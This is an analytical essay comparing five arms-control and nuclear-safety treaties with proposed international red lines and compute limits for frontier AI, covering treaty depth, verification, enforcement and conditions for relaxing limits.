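Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), against a group of scholars they called the managerial school. Those scholars had found that states mostly keep their agreements and that the threat of punishment has little to do with it. They argued that failures to comply usually result from ambiguous text, weak administration, or social and economic changes outside the state's control. They therefore expected technical help, transparency and better ways to settle disputes to achieve more than sanctions.

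Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high but doubted what it proved. They imagined a school board member who wants to cut the music budget. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras now have 75 per cent fewer rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts about as many mistakes in each and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But orchestras that rehearse less may choose easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break. High compliance may therefore show only that they avoided difficult commitments.

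Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggested measuring the treaty's depth against the situation when it was signed, or the trend before it. By that test, some famous agreements were shallow. SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, required significant cuts in missile launchers and bombers, but its other provisions allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 per cent.

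They argue on theoretical grounds that deeper agreements need stronger punishments. Suppose two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to reduce them. Both gain, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff while the other cuts. As the agreed cuts get larger, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. In their numerical example, the threat of suspending the deal for two periods can sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Even the threat of ending it for good can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the researchers' assumptions, but world trade rules followed a similar pattern. Under the old rules, either side in a dispute could block a ruling. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objected.

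One reply is that states have no reason to cheat on some international problems. If countries agree on a common radio frequency for distress calls, none of them gains by using a different one, so the agreement can change what they do without any punishment. Downs and colleagues concede that their argument "fizzles" if such problems are much more common in important areas than they assume.

How well that reply applies to AI depends on the danger. A government that fears losing control of its own systems has a reason to avoid building one that copies itself, even if a rival builds one. A system that can break into foreign military networks is useful to its owner, and even more useful if the rival has given up its own. A red line on replication may therefore need less enforcement than a red line on cyberattacks, if governments believe the danger of losing control is real. But the Beijing scientists'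 red line on replication also covers self-improvement, and a company that gave up self-improvement while its competitors continued would probably fall behind.

### Five treaties compared

The table compares four prohibitions and one treaty that relies on reporting. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists 189 parties to that treaty. The number for the chemical weapons treaty comes from TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*, and the number for the nuclear weapons ban comes from allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). The figures for the treaties on blinding lasers and nuclear safety are approximate.

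| Treaty | What it forbids or requires | Parties | Did states with the technology join? | Verification | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Bans developing, producing, acquiring and stockpiling biological weapons | 189 | Nearly all; Israel did not | No inspections; members can complain to the Security Council | The Soviet Union secretly broke it |
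| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997 | Bans the weapons; requires members to destroy stocks and declare relevant activities | 193 | Nearly all, including the United States and Russia | Declarations and inspections | Members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
| Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, adopted in 1995 | Bans using or transferring lasers designed to blind people permanently | Over 100 | Yes, including the United States, Russia and China | None | No known large-scale use |
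| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 2021 | Bans developing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons | 75 | No nuclear-armed state | International safeguards on nuclear material; members must still choose a body to verify disarmament | No nuclear-armed state has disarmed under it |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996 | Requires members to regulate civil nuclear plants, report on their safety and attend peer reviews | Over 90 | Nearly all countries with nuclear power plants | Other members review each country's report | Regular reviews, but no power to order changes |

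The treaties with the most and the fewest members are both prohibitions, so a ban does not by itself make states more or less likely to join. Membership numbers are also hard to compare. Only about thirty countries run nuclear power plants, so many members of the nuclear safety convention have none, whereas any country could be the victim of a biological weapon. Five treaties are too few to isolate a cause, but the differences between them suggest what matters.

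### Who has to give something up

How much powerful states would have to give up best explains the pattern. The nuclear ban adds little for a country that has no nuclear weapons and has already promised never to acquire them. The nine nuclear-armed states would have to give up arsenals that held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). They remain outside the treaty, as do 33 "umbrella" states that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The treaty would therefore require the deepest changes from states that refuse to join.

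South Africa presided over the treaty's first review conference in November and December 2026. Its foreign minister says in Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) that it is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them. But South Africa destroyed its weapons decades before the treaty existed.

Supporters of the nuclear weapons ban can point out that its 75 parties and 26 other signatories are a majority of the world's countries, and that a widely shared norm may eventually put pressure on the rest. Opponents argue that the treaty is divisive and could undermine the older non-proliferation treaty, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. A capability red line for AI would face the same dispute if a hundred countries joined but the United States and China did not.

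The Biological Weapons Convention attracted the powerful states, partly because it required little change from some of them. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, three years before the convention opened for signature. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recounts that the Soviet Union joined but kept a large secret programme, which Russia's president Boris Yeltsin later admitted. Because the convention had no inspectors, even a state that wanted the weapons could sign at little risk. The convention's membership of 189 states is therefore weak evidence of how deep its commitments are.

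States banned blinding lasers before armies had come to depend on them, and supporters of AI red lines hope for the same timing. The protocol is also narrow. It doesn't prohibit lasers that measure distance or disable optical equipment, even if they happen to blind someone, and it doesn't stop states from developing or owning the banned weapon. In the terms used for AI, it is a use prohibition with a ban on transfers. Armed forces find autonomous weapons much more attractive, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that members of the same parent convention needed more than ten years of talks to agree even on a two-year process for drafting rules.

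The Convention on Nuclear Safety shows how a procedural treaty can place a light burden on its members. Each member decides how to make its plants safe and then reports to the others for peer review. Members are supposed to separate their nuclear regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear power, but peer review had not forced Japan to do so, and its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power when the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011.

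After the disaster, Switzerland proposed an amendment that was close to an outcome rule. It would have required new plants to be designed to avoid releases that contaminate land beyond the site for a long time, and operators to improve existing plants towards the same goal. The United States and others opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a declaration without legal force instead. This supports the view that states accept reporting more easily than a required result. It also supports the complaint that they may never move from reporting to required results, even after a disaster gives them good reason to.

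### How clear the banned object is

Clearly defining what a treaty bans seems to help less with membership than one might expect. Nuclear weapons are easier to define than almost any other weapon, yet the nuclear ban has the fewest members of the five treaties. The biological convention has one of the vaguest bans. Scientists can use the same microbes and equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, so the convention forbids agents whose types or quantities have no peaceful or protective justification. *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, points out that the convention does not ban biodefence programmes. The vagueness may even have helped it gain members, since a government can describe almost any research as defensive.

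Clear treaty terms matter more when somebody has to prove a breach. The United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, and Russia has accused the United States over laboratories in Ukraine. The convention has no inspectors to settle such disputes. A member can complain to the Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, including Russia and the United States, can veto an investigation, and the Council has never opened one under the convention.

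Half a century after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, its members are still trying to strengthen it, and verification is one of the subjects on which they disagree. According to CBW Events (2026), their current working group had spent 50 working days on substantive questions, had ten days left in a four-year process, and was due to report to a review conference in 2027.

An AI capability is more like a biological agent than a warhead in that attackers and defenders want many of the same skills. The difficulty of measuring such capabilities might therefore matter less when states agree on a red line than when one accuses another of crossing it.

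### A ban with inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that negotiators can combine prohibitions with procedures. Its members may not develop, produce, possess or use chemical weapons. They must also declare any stocks, destroy them while inspectors watch, pass national laws that bind private companies, and report on factories that handle chemicals of concern.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bases its reporting rules on how dangerous and how useful a chemical is. It lists chemicals in three schedules. The strictest covers substances such as sarin, which have almost no use except as weapons. The most lenient covers substances such as phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War that companies now use in large quantities to make plastics. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of a chemical on the most lenient schedule in a year must declare it, and one that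 makes more than 200 tonnes can expect inspections.

The general ban also applies to chemicals that are not on any list. Chlorine, for example, is too common in industry to be listed, but using it as a weapon is still illegal. An AI agreement could likewise combine a broad prohibition, which would cover dangers nobody had foreseen, with a detailed schedule of the tests and reports required of companies in cases experts already understand.

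Nearly every country joined the treaty despite these demands. One reason may be that members restrict trade in some listed chemicals with non-members, so a country with a chemical industry loses business by staying out. The market-access condition that Macron wants for the Paris Call would work similarly if enough large markets applied it.

Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. By that test, the Chemical Weapons Convention looks deeper than the Biological Weapons Convention, because it required the United States and Russia to destroy enormous stocks under inspection. But some of this destruction would probably have happened anyway, since the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1990, before the convention existed, to stop producing chemical weapons and destroy most of those they had.

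The treaty's procedures have been less effective against a determined government. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but the treaty organisation's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine. Other members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, which is a light penalty for such a serious breach. Inspectors can establish what happened, but governments must agree on any punishment. Downs and colleagues likewise argue that transparency matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

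### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Weapons treaties mostly ban objects that someone has to make on purpose, or acts that a state decides to commit. An AI capability can appear without any such decision. For example, a company that trains a larger model to help programmers may find that the model can also break into banks' computer systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attributes this to the fact that a model's behaviour emerges from automated training.

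The chemical industry has a partial parallel. Some factories that make materials for non-stick coatings produce a highly toxic gas as a by-product. The convention lists the gas on its second schedule, which controls it without closing the industry. But chemists know which process produces the gas and can measure how much there is, whereas an AI developer may learn of a new capability only after training, or after customers have begun to use the model.

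A capability red line would need rules for accidental breaches, which a ban on a weapon hardly needs. If accidental and deliberate breaches carried the same penalty, developers would have a strong reason not to check finished models for forbidden capabilities. A treaty could require a developer that finds one to report it at once, isolate the model, and either remove the capability or delete the model within a fixed time. The capability would still be banned, but much of what the treaty required in practice would be procedural.

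The chemical and nuclear safety treaties already require governments to regulate private companies, so the fact that private companies develop frontier AI is less of an obstacle than it may seem. However, a ban on a general AI skill could prevent developers from selling their best products, while a ban on sarin costs industry almost nothing.

Finke compares limits on AI with both environmental and weapons treaties, because such limits would carry economic costs while reducing a potentially catastrophic risk. The Paris Agreement on climate change has 194 parties and relies heavily on national plans and reports. New plans were due in February 2025, but by September only 57 parties had submitted one. The United States has withdrawn twice. Broad membership has evidently not ensured that states follow even the agreement's procedures.

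### When a limit should end

A ban on biological weapons has no obvious end point, since nobody expects them to become safe. A limit on AI is different because safety research might make acceptable a system that would be too dangerous today. Finke examined eight arms-control and environmental agreements, including the biological and nuclear bans, and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. The agreements mainly regulate how a single state can leave.

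Finke's own proposal is an upper limit on the computing power used to train a model, which he assumes the NATO countries and China have accepted. He argues that a condition for raising the limit should, roughly in order of importance, reflect the real risk, leave states enough control over their own affairs, be easy to check and preferably have worked in earlier treaties. These aims often conflict. A fixed date is easy to check but doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research is a better guide, though experts may disagree about how much is enough. A long period without serious incidents is fairly easy to verify, but it would not prove that development without the limit was safe. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

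Finke therefore recommends that the limit start at once and run for five years, while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. He adapts this from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, under which states committed to research before they agreed on binding cuts. Because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion did, he would impose the restrictions first and leave only the conditions for relaxing them until later.

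A state could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, to give the parties time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. A withdrawal clause would make any red line in the treaty less permanent. Such clauses are common but contentious. The United States used one in 2002 to leave a treaty limiting missile defences, and many states still do not accept North Korea's withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty in 2003.

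Finke thinks capability red lines might not need conditions for relaxing them if they captured the danger directly, and he mentions autonomous replication and cyberattacks as possible subjects. But nobody yet has definitions that would hold up against developers trying to evade them. For now, he sees more promise in a limit that inspectors can check more easily, with conditions for raising it. Such a limit would, however, restrict harmless large models along with dangerous ones.

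The weakest part of Finke's scenario is enforcement. He deliberately assumes that no party can halt another's training, so a great power would comply mainly to protect its reputation. By Downs and colleagues' reasoning, a damaged reputation is a small penalty for breaking such a deep agreement. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. Downs and colleagues call the same treaty the most ambitious arms-control agreement ever made, but also the one with the most compliance problems. American officials knew of or suspected some of Japan's violations, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively. A deep limit on AI would need penalties that governments had agreed on in advance and were willing to impose on a powerful member.
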